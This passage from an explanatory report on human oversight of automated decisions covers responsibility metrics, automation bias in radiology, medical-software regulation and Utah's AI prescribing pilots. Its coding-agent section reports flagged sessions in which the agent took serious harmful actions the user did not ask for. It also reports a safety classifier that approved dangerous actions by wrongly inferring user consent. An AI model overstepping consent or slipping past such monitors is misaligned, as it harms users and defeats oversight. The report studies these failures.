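Entropy describes a distribution, so the formula needs many cases and a reviewer whose behaviour stays stable. For single events, such as the tenant losing the flat, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two scores. One measures how much the reviewer's own observations contributed to what a rational person would have believed. The other measures how reasonable the reviewer's action was, given that belief and how bad each possible mistake would be.

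In their example, an alarm system reports an event that occurs in 20% of cases. Based on the alarm alone, the probability of the event is 72%. Based only on what the operator has seen, it is 1%. The best combination of the two gives 8%. The operator's share in forming this belief is 79%, and ignoring the alarm gets the highest possible score for reasonableness. The event had occurred, and ignoring it had bad consequences, but the operator still made a good decision.

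Separating the quality of a decision from its result helps anyone investigating an accident. But the reasonableness score has technical weaknesses. It depends on the units in which the investigator states costs and benefits, and it was close to 0 or 1 in most of the cases Douer and Meyer computed.

A bigger problem is that the score depends on the information a person had at the time. Colin had only the software's recommendation. If the software is usually right, signing was the best decision given that information, so he gets full marks. An assessor could mark him down only by counting the letter he never opened as information he had. The question of whether unread information counts also arose for "epistemic access" in the four conditions for effective oversight, and the mathematics doesn't settle it.

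*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) offers a measure of responsibility that needs no probabilities. An action's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote was decisive and has a degree of 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. An action that did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

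Colin's degree of responsibility is 1 because the payments could not have stopped without his signature. His score on the entropy formula is 0 because anyone who knew the recommendation could have predicted what he would do. Together, these scores are a fair description of nominal approval, although a careful reviewer of faultless software would get the same scores.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible. Say ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The average can instead cover the situations the person should have thought possible, so an investigator could judge Colin by what the file contained. The definitions deliberately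 leave out intentions and alternative courses of action, so they cannot show whether anyone acted wrongly.

### Override rates

A simpler statistic is the *override rate*, the share of machine outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects. Suppose a reviewer overrides 6 recommendations in 1,000, all of them correctly. If the software made 50 errors, the reviewer caught 12% of them and missed 44, but if it made only 6, the reviewer caught them all. The override rate is 0.6% in both cases, so interpreting it requires knowing how many errors the software made.

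When the error rate is known, even a record with no overrides can be informative. Suppose 5% of the recommendations are wrong for the clerk with 400 files a day, which makes 20 errors a day. A reviewer with an even chance of catching each error would have about a one-in-a-million chance of missing all 20, so a day without overrides would show that the review was close to worthless. If only one of the 400 recommendations was wrong, the same reviewer would have no overrides on about half of all days.

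The table below compares five reviewers who each handle 1,000 recommendations, half of them to stop payments. For each of the first four, the software makes 50 wrong recommendations, 25 of them to stop payments. The figures for the random reviewers are averages.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs reversed | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0% | 0 of 50 | 0 | 0 |
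| Reverses 2% at random | 2% | 1 of 50 | 19 | 0.14 |
| Reads the files and catches most errors | 4% | 40 of 50 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25 of 50 | 475 | 1 |
| Reads the files, but the software is never wrong | 0% | None to correct | 0 | 0 |

Neither the override rate nor the entropy score ranks the good reviewers highest. The two middle columns do, but filling them in requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. The table also shows the danger of setting a minimum override rate. A reviewer who reads nothing could meet a 2% minimum, and 19 people in every 1,000 would receive a wrong decision that the software had got right.

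### Planted errors, review times and second readings

The office can estimate what share of errors a reviewer catches by planting files with deliberately wrong recommendations among the ordinary ones and counting how many of the planted files the reviewer rejects. If Meera rejects 6 of 50 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 12%, and the office doesn't need to know how often the software errs in normal use. Planted errors test whether the reviewer would still have approved if the evidence had been different.

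The estimate depends on which errors are planted. A file with a glaring contradiction makes a reviewer look better than they are, while nobody could have spotted the merged records that lost the tenant the flat without access to the source registers. The estimate also depends on how many errors are planted. With 6 catches in 50, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 6% to 24%. Planting more errors narrows this range, but clerks who meet one every hour may become more suspicious than they are on a normal day. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes a similar problem in radiology, where a reading list with an unusually high share of cancers may shift a radiologist's threshold for flagging an image without the radiologist noticing. Someone also has to intercept the planted cases before they do harm.

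Colin and Meera would both sign off on most of the planted errors, so this test doesn't distinguish between them. Logs of the time available and the time used would, because Colin spent only a few seconds of his ten minutes on the file, while Meera never had more than 72 seconds. Time per case has also become evidence in disputes over military targeting and insurance claims. It is better evidence that a review was empty than that it was real, because nobody can read a ten-minute file in 72 seconds, but a reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

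A blind second reading can provide the missing number of errors. Another reviewer judges a random sample of the same files without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Comparing the results gives an estimate of how often the software is wrong and how much its recommendation influenced the first reviewer. Some breast screening programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram. An AI system can replace one of them as an independent reader instead of advising the other, so that it doesn't influence the remaining radiologist's judgment.

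Second readings are expensive, so they have to be limited to a sample of files. They are also inconclusive where the rules leave room for judgment. The second reader could disagree with Ruth about her tenant even if both of them had reviewed the file.

### Wrong advice in medical experiments

Much of the experimental evidence on planted errors comes from radiology, where researchers can compare a reading with a reference diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

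| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Unlike Colin and Meera, these readers had the evidence and the training to assess it. They met the formal conditions for a real review but still mostly followed the suggestion when it was wrong. The size of the effect would probably be different in hospitals. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to what they believe is AI advice. It also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

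In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI's finding was a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating of "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19. The result is encouraging but not firm, because each group had only 30 readings.

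A false all-clear may be harder to resist than a false alarm, because an alarm points to something the reader can check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the AI wrongly cleared some mammograms that showed cancer. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at those cases for less time. The all-clear seems to have affected how hard they searched, before they had any finding to weigh against it. A hospital could watch for this by comparing viewing times for images the software cleared with those for images it flagged.

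Telling people to be careful has had limited success. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* summarises chest X-ray experiments in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of the AI's reasoning do not consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to the AI when its output is harder to check.

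These experiments can overstate the problem if researchers count every wrong answer that matches the AI's as a sign of bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used such a rule with radiology residents who received wrong interpretations from a language model. Some residents might have made the same mistake unaided, so researchers need to compare the count with readings done without AI.

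Reviewers who change their minds after seeing the AI's output may have reconsidered the case rather than deferred to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some residents said they revised their ratings because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than themselves. The first group had looked at the image again and the second may not have, but both would be recorded as agreeing with the AI. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

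Following advice is also often the right policy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved decisions, while wrong advice made them worse than no advice. An AI assistant for pathologists improved their overall performance but misled them on some hard cases. A hospital may reasonably accept that tradeoff, but it should not then describe the pathologist as a safeguard against the assistant's errors on hard cases.

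### Clerks who distrusted the software

Clerks in Polish job centres behaved differently from the radiologists, who followed wrong advice because they believed it. According to the annual report GISWatch, these centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and each entry earned between 0 and 8 points. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. The software put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

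Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, studied these centres through interviews, documents and statistics. Clerks were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. Automation bias is therefore a poor explanation for their reluctance, and training them to be more sceptical would have achieved little. The study relates the reluctance to the clerks' circumstances, including ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, management and working conditions. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later paper on the same system, groups the influences on oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

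Secrecy may have made human review even harder. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the selection criteria were hidden in the algorithm and that officials did not disclose its operating rules. A clerk who does not know how the scoring works can suspect that a profile is wrong but cannot find the entry that caused the error.

Some clerks worked around the software without openly correcting it. With 22 answers to choose from, for example, a clerk could in principle enter the one most likely to produce the profile they thought right. The record would then show no override, although the clerk had in effect chosen the profile. This is the reverse of nominal approval, because a person decides but the records make it look as if the machine did. A low override rate could result from either, and an investigator would have to interview clerks or compare their notes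 with their entries to tell which had happened.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

Some of the largest published figures on approvals concern software developers who use coding agents, AI systems that write programs and run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the company's engineers, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*), an automated classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the approval rate at 97%.

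An approval rate of 97% has the same weakness as any override rate. Most commands are harmless, and a careful developer would approve nearly all of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted for approval, so they were not simply agreeing to everything. Plans are fewer and easier to read than commands. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different one, so the 39% doesn't show how many bad plans they caught.

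Anthropic measured how often people reject dangerous commands by planting them in permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

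The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught 6 of those. If the testers had reviewed only the commands that the classifier let through, they would have stopped about one in twenty of the dangerous ones.

The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers guarding their own code may do better. Still, the commands were obviously dangerous, and testers could have stopped each one by reading a line of text. Most of them were in Colin's position rather than Meera's, although the steady stream of prompts helped put them there.

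Data from real use point the same way, with more uncertainty. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had also set up rules that approve certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still saw. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an account of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users granted the agent more autonomy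 as they gained experience. A standing approval may be a better basis for responsibility than the fiftieth manual approval in an afternoon, because it is at least a single decision that the user could have thought about.

Developers say they want something quite different. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 448 Microsoft developers about how much autonomy they would give AI. Most accepted AI producing work under their oversight, and those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on their behalf. These are stated preferences, and the planted commands show that such oversight can achieve little once the prompts become routine.

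In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. The classifier now gives most approvals, and the user sees a prompt again if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. An earlier version approved 17% of a set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a set of changes had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

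### Conditions under which review works

Human review sometimes catches errors, and the experiments suggest that this depends partly on how many requests the reviewer has already answered. The testers were more than three times as likely to stop a dangerous command early in a session as after 50 prompts. Testers who answered many prompts may have differed from the rest, but the comparison supports asking for approval less often and only where the answer matters. In the benefits office, the clerk could review 40 doubtful files instead of 400 mixed ones.

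Expertise and independent information also help, though expertise did not fully protect the experienced radiologists who read mammograms. In Douer and Meyer's model, people contribute substantially only if they have information the machine lacks or are better at some part of the task. A clerk who sees only the software's summary has neither advantage, but being able to telephone the tenant would provide one.

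Reviewers can fail by rejecting correct recommendations as well as by accepting wrong ones, and how they work with the system also matters. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reviews earlier trials of language models as aids to diagnosis. In one, access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning on written cases, even though the model did well alone. The physicians evidently failed to benefit from good advice, the opposite of rubber-stamping. A later trial found a modest improvement, and other work suggests larger gains when physicians are trained to use AI or when the tool is part of a collaborative procedure. The copilot study itself, which gave physicians suggestions during simulated consultations, found signs of over-reliance. A test that plants only wrong recommendations can detect over-reliance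 but will miss reviewers who reject correct advice.

For some tasks, a real review may not be worth having. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, the AI never ruled out the correct action in the first nine situations. Participants who could select only one action, and so had no real choice, made better and faster decisions than those with two, four or six. If a machine is that much better than the people who oversee it, an organisation has to choose between more accurate outcomes and a person who really decides, and it should say which it has chosen.

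Legislators have rarely asked for evidence on any of this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. He proposed that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before it relies on an algorithm. Under that proposal, the benefits office would have to test its reviewers with planted errors, at 72 seconds a file, before counting their signatures as a safeguard.

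## How medical software is categorised by its declared use

Medical regulators, like Green, want a product checked before anyone relies on it, but they start from the manufacturer's description of what the software is for. Official guidance in the United States and Europe refers to the scheme in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), usually cited as N12.

N12 covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, such as a program that reads brain scans on an ordinary computer. It does not cover the code that controls a pacemaker. The scheme has no legal force of its own. IMDRF offered it as a common vocabulary and left each country's regulator to decide what manufacturers must do.

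### Three conditions and three roles

Two factors determine the category. One is the state of the patient's condition:

- *Critical*: accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration in health. The condition may be life-threatening or require major treatment, and the patients may be fragile, as children are.
- *Serious*: accurate diagnosis is vital to avoid unnecessary procedures such as a biopsy, or timely treatment is important to limit irreversible harm. The disease progresses at a moderate pace, is often curable and is not normally urgent.
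- *Non-serious*: accurate diagnosis and treatment are important but not critical. The disease progresses slowly and predictably, and needs only minor treatment.

The other factor is the significance of the software's information for the healthcare decision:

- *Treat or diagnose*: someone will use the output to take immediate or near-term action, by treating the patient or by detecting a disease.
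- *Drive clinical management*: the output aids treatment or diagnosis, sorts patients by urgency or picks up early signs of disease, and so guides the next test or treatment.
- *Inform clinical management*: the output presents options or gathers information, and triggers no immediate or near-term action.

Together they give four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

| What the software's information does | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
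|---|---|---|---|
| Informs clinical management | I | I | II |
| Drives clinical management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

The table follows a simple rule. Number the conditions from 1 (non-serious) to 3 (critical) and the roles from 1 (inform) to 3 (treat or diagnose). Then

category = max(1, condition + role − 2).

A step down in the software's role therefore lowers the category by as much as a step down in the severity of the disease, unless the category is already I. Two of IMDRF's examples concern skin lesions that may be cancerous. Software that measures a lesion's structure and identifies the lesion as malignant or benign is in category IV. Software that photographs a lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement the other information a clinician uses for the diagnosis, is in category III.

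The manufacturer sets the row and the column by writing a *definition statement*, which describes the software's role, the condition it addresses and its core functions. If the statement covers several conditions, the category is based on the most severe one. If lay people will use the software for a serious condition without specialist support, IMDRF treats the condition as critical. The manufacturer has to reconsider the category if it changes the statement. If a hospital uses the software in some other way, the statement doesn't change, so the category stays the same.

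### What the category leaves out

N12 lists 16 aspects of medical software that can affect patient safety. They include how far users depend on the output and whether they can detect an error in it, the facts needed to distinguish Ruth from Colin. IMDRF doesn't use them to categorise software because a statement of intended use doesn't reveal them.

Medical software is categorised by its declared use because a regulator needs the category before the product goes on sale, and clinicians' reliance on it will vary from one hospital to the next. If actual reliance determined the category, the same program could be in category III on one ward and category IV on another.

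The definitions of the three conditions do indirectly account for the user's ability to spot errors. IMDRF notes that urgency in a critical condition can affect the user's ability to reflect on the output. For serious conditions, it assumes that the lack of urgency allows the user to detect wrong recommendations. The amount of checking expected under N12 is therefore inferred from the disease. Meera's office shows why this inference is unreliable. She has to decide in 72 seconds because of her employer's quota, not because of anything about housing benefit. A radiologist with a long worklist may have just as little time for a slow-growing tumour.

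Later in the document, IMDRF warns that users can get used to software and stop questioning inaccurate output. It advises manufacturers to disclose the limits of their algorithms and data so that users can challenge the results. Neither the warning nor the advice affects the software's category.

### Stroke software declared as an aid

A stroke can come from a blocked artery or from bleeding in the brain. A clot-dissolving drug can save brain tissue if an artery is blocked but can kill the patient if the brain is bleeding, so doctors have to tell the two apart quickly. IMDRF puts software in category IV if it analyses scans to make this distinction for treatment decisions, because it diagnoses a critical condition.

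Suppose a manufacturer sells the same program but declares only that it assists a physician, who makes the diagnosis from the scan, the examination and the patient's history. The condition is still critical, but the software now drives clinical management instead of diagnosing, so it falls into category III.

Two hospitals buy the program, which misses bleeding in 10 of every 1,000 scans. At the first hospital, physicians study each scan themselves and catch 8 of the 10 errors, so 2 patients wrongly receive the drug. At the second, one physician covers the whole emergency department at night and orders the drug whenever the program reports no bleeding, so all 10 patients receive it. The program's category is the same at both hospitals, but the second uses it as a category IV product.

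The manufacturer may have been sincere, but it still benefits from the modest statement, which lowers the category and makes the physician the formal decider. IMDRF provides some protection against insincere statements because it defines intended use as the manufacturer's objective intent, as reflected in its specifications, instructions and other information. A company that calls its product an aid but advertises it as a way to manage without a radiologist has contradicted its own statement. The definition doesn't help when the manufacturer's statement was honest but the night shift used the software differently.

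### Four degrees of autonomy

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), known as N81, supplements N12. It describes features that manufacturers should consider when assessing a product's risks. These features include the software's place in the clinical workflow, how well users can evaluate its reasoning, and its degree of autonomy.

| Degree of autonomy | How the output affects care |
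|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | A user considers it when making a decision |
| Supervised | It takes effect without approval, but a user supervises and can intervene or stop the device |
| Conditionally autonomous | It takes effect without a user in some cases, while others go to a clinician |
| Autonomous | It takes effect without any user's intervention |

Non-autonomous software has a human in the loop, and supervised software has a human on the loop. Conditional autonomy is the most useful addition because it covers products that handle some patients' cases differently from others. This category has no single place on the ten-level scale.

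Nominal approval doesn't fit this list well. The software isn't autonomous, because the physician on the night shift orders the drug. But calling it non-autonomous implies that the physician considered its output, and a physician who follows a label automatically has hardly considered it.

N81's questions for manufacturers are more helpful here. They include whether the user has enough time to review the basis for the output, and whether the software produces so many alerts that users stop responding to them, which IMDRF calls "notification fatigue". They also cover whether a health professional is in the loop and whether a single software failure could cause the whole clinical task to fail. Honest answers about the second hospital's night shift would show that the physician's review is weak. But the questions are optional, and the answers do not determine the software's category.

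IMDRF also notes that experts have no agreed method for estimating how often software fails. It suggests setting the probability of failure to 1 and then working out the risk from what happens next. For the stroke program, this means assuming that it has missed a bleed and asking whether the physician would notice, which N12's category does not show. IMDRF does not assume that a trained user always makes a product safer. In its example of software for heart failure patients, giving clinicians access to the data may reduce some hazards, but the software then has to convey the information properly to both patients and clinicians.

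### Patients below the threshold

N81's longest example is software that searches electronic health records for adults with prediabetes and calculates each patient's likelihood of developing diabetes. If the result exceeds a threshold, a clinician sees the case and decides whether to order further tests. The software does not notify the clinician about the other patients.

Suppose a clinic runs the software on 10,000 adults, of whom 2,000 have prediabetes. The software flags 1,700 of them, along with some healthy people. Clinicians who checked every flagged record could remove all the false alarms, but they would find none of the 300 patients the software missed. The clinic's override rate would not reveal those patients either, because it covers only the cases clinicians saw.

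IMDRF recognises the problem and says that it could result in "no decision made" for these patients. That description is too generous, because a decision was made for them, although nobody signed it. Each of the 300 went without a follow-up test because the software's score was below a threshold, and in the example the company devised the calculation behind that threshold. The company therefore made the decision, along with the clinic to the extent that it accepted the threshold.

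How serious this is depends on what would have happened without the software, and N81 gives two different accounts of that. In one passage, the software lets clinicians perform a task they would not otherwise perform. In another, it replaces a manual review of the patient's record. The 300 patients are no worse off than before if the first account is right, but if the second is right, some of them have lost a review that might have found their condition. A clinic could find out which account applies to it by checking how many cases its doctors identified before it installed the software.

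IMDRF considers the overall risk fairly low, because prediabetes is not an emergency and routine care offers other chances to find it. That seems reasonable for prediabetes, but much less reasonable for software that sorts scans for suspected cancer. In either case, the clinic could have a clinician review a random sample of unflagged records without seeing the scores. This would show how many patients the threshold excludes by mistake, and someone would then be answerable for the decision to keep it.

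### The American test of independent review

US law considers directly whether a clinician can check a recommendation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software does not count as a medical device at all, which exempts it from the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency explains how it interprets the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, though the statute is. To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four criteria:

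1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It enables them to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

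Two of the FDA's examples show how the fourth criterion works. Both programs, one for cancer and one for depression, rank approved treatments by matching a patient's records to a database of clinical studies. The FDA classifies the depression software as a device, but not the cancer software, because only the cancer software gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient.

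The FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It adds that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is therefore regulated as a device, while software that estimates a patient's future risk of such events can fall outside device regulation.

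This approach deals with the stroke example better than N12 does. The program analyses scans, so it is a device whatever its manufacturer calls it. Software that does not analyse images can also be a device. In another FDA example, software uses a radiologist's score from a head scan to indicate whether to start a specific drug, and it is a device partly because the decision is urgent.

The FDA revised the guidance twice in January 2026, and the version of 29 January is current. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency moved the limit on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach. It still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The FDA also says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation,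 if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The recommendation may well be correct, but a clinician who sees only one option is in much the same position as the benefits clerk.

The main weakness of the fourth criterion is that it concerns only what the software makes possible. The software still qualifies for the exemption if a doctor receives every study report and opens none of them, as in Colin's case. In its examples, the FDA expects the intended user to have enough time and training, but it assesses the product rather than a particular hospital's rota. The FDA does not review software before sale when it is not a device, so the clinician's judgment may be the only check from outside the company, and there may be no outside check if the clinician's approval is nominal.

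The criterion also barely covers omissions, because it applies to recommendations that the software presents, and the software presents none for a patient below the prediabetes threshold. The FDA's own account of automation bias includes failing to act because no prompt appeared.

### Europe's Rule 11

Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation classifies software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions by the harm those decisions could cause. Such software is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes has separate criteria, and all other software is in class I. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's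 case before the product goes on sale.

This wording doesn't distinguish software that makes a diagnosis from software that informs one. Read literally, it would put the stroke program in class III under either description, because a wrong decision about the drug can kill. The EU's official guidance on the rule restores the distinction by adopting N12's three roles. For a critical condition, software that treats or diagnoses is in class III, software that drives clinical management is in class IIb, and software that informs it is in class IIa. The manufacturer's choice of words can therefore once again lower the class.

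The literal reading rightly gives no credit for a human review that may never happen, but it could subject modest tools, such as a program that displays treatment options, to the same scrutiny as software that makes the diagnosis. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Rule 11 as part of a wider revision of the device rules.

### Who accepts liability for an autonomous diagnosis

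A risk category doesn't determine who pays compensation when the software is wrong, but some manufacturers of autonomous products have volunteered to pay. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it in 2018. Staff in a primary care clinic take the photographs, and the software reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist. No clinician has to interpret the images. The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance.

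This arrangement places liability with the company whose software makes the diagnosis. Primary care staff generally cannot diagnose retinopathy from a photograph, so if they had to approve each result, their approval would be a formality from the outset. The company's promise covers the software's errors, but not those of a clinic that photographs the wrong patient or ignores a referral. The promise is also voluntary, so another company could sell software that plays the same part in the decision as an aid and leave the physician responsible for the diagnosis, at least until a patient sues the company over a defective product.

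Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst* that in November the American Medical Association called for federal and state legislation to shield physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, provided the physicians used the products as intended. The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and it wants hospitals and insurers that require the use of a particular product to be responsible for harmful errors.

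The condition "as intended" could exclude the physicians who most need protection. Someone who treats an aid's output as the diagnosis has not used the aid as intended, so the physician on the night shift might lose protection because they had too little time to review the output properly. Under the association's policy, the hospital would become responsible only if it had required physicians to use the product.

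### Pilots of autonomous prescribing in Utah

Utah has gone beyond diagnosis and is testing whether software can prescribe. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the country's first state-approved programme in which an AI system can legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions. The system, developed by the company Doctronic, covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

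The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of the pilot. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each prescription soon after the system issues it. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample. Throughout, the system must pass complex cases to a physician, and it may not start new prescriptions, change treatment plans or renew controlled substances. In N81's terms, the system is non-autonomous in the first phase and conditionally autonomous by the third.

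On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day, because a physician was still reviewing every refill decision. That reason is weaker if physicians approved the decisions without really checking them. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is some evidence against rubber-stamping, since reviewers who signed everything would probably agree with the system more often than that. It would be stronger evidence if the reviewers had formed their own view before seeing the system's.

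About three months after the launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where clinicians had disagreed with the system, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The office said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions.

The first phase has to produce evidence as well as prevent errors, because the system moves on only if the reviews show that it is consistently safe. Sources differ on how many reviews this takes. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* gives the first 250 patients, whereas Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If they caught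 only half of the errors, it could be about 2.4%. Approving renewals without properly checking them would let errors through and make the system look ready for less supervision. Dinsmore says about 10% of renewals are sampled in the last phase, so no clinician would check the other 90% or so.

Utah has since approved other pilots, including one that lets the company Legion Health renew certain psychiatric drugs. In October 2026 the state added three more, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). The acne pilot includes starting new treatments, which Doctronic's agreement prohibits.

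In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello explains that courts have not settled who is liable, mostly because no one has brought the question to them. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that this coverage may influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility, but advises clinicians to examine their own exposure.

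On 24 November 2026, Utah's AI policy office published draft legislation that would classify clinical AI partly by the quality of human review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes. An *assistive* system cannot act on a patient until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision". A *directive* system acts first, within limits set by an approved protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterwards. An *integrated autonomous* system can diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. A review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them. The draft would also hold the company responsible as a provider and would not shield it from malpractice claims.

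This differs substantially from N12, because a signature alone would no longer show that a human had reviewed the case. If physicians approved every prescription unread, the system would be prescribing without meaningful review, which fits the description of an autonomous system. But it might also count as assistive, since clicking "approve" is arguably an affirmative decision. Legislators could remove the ambiguity by requiring meaningful review for the assistive class as well. Regulators would then need not only the manufacturer's description but also evidence of how clinicians actually work, such as how long they spend on reviews and whether they catch planted errors.

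## How driving levels assign expected roles

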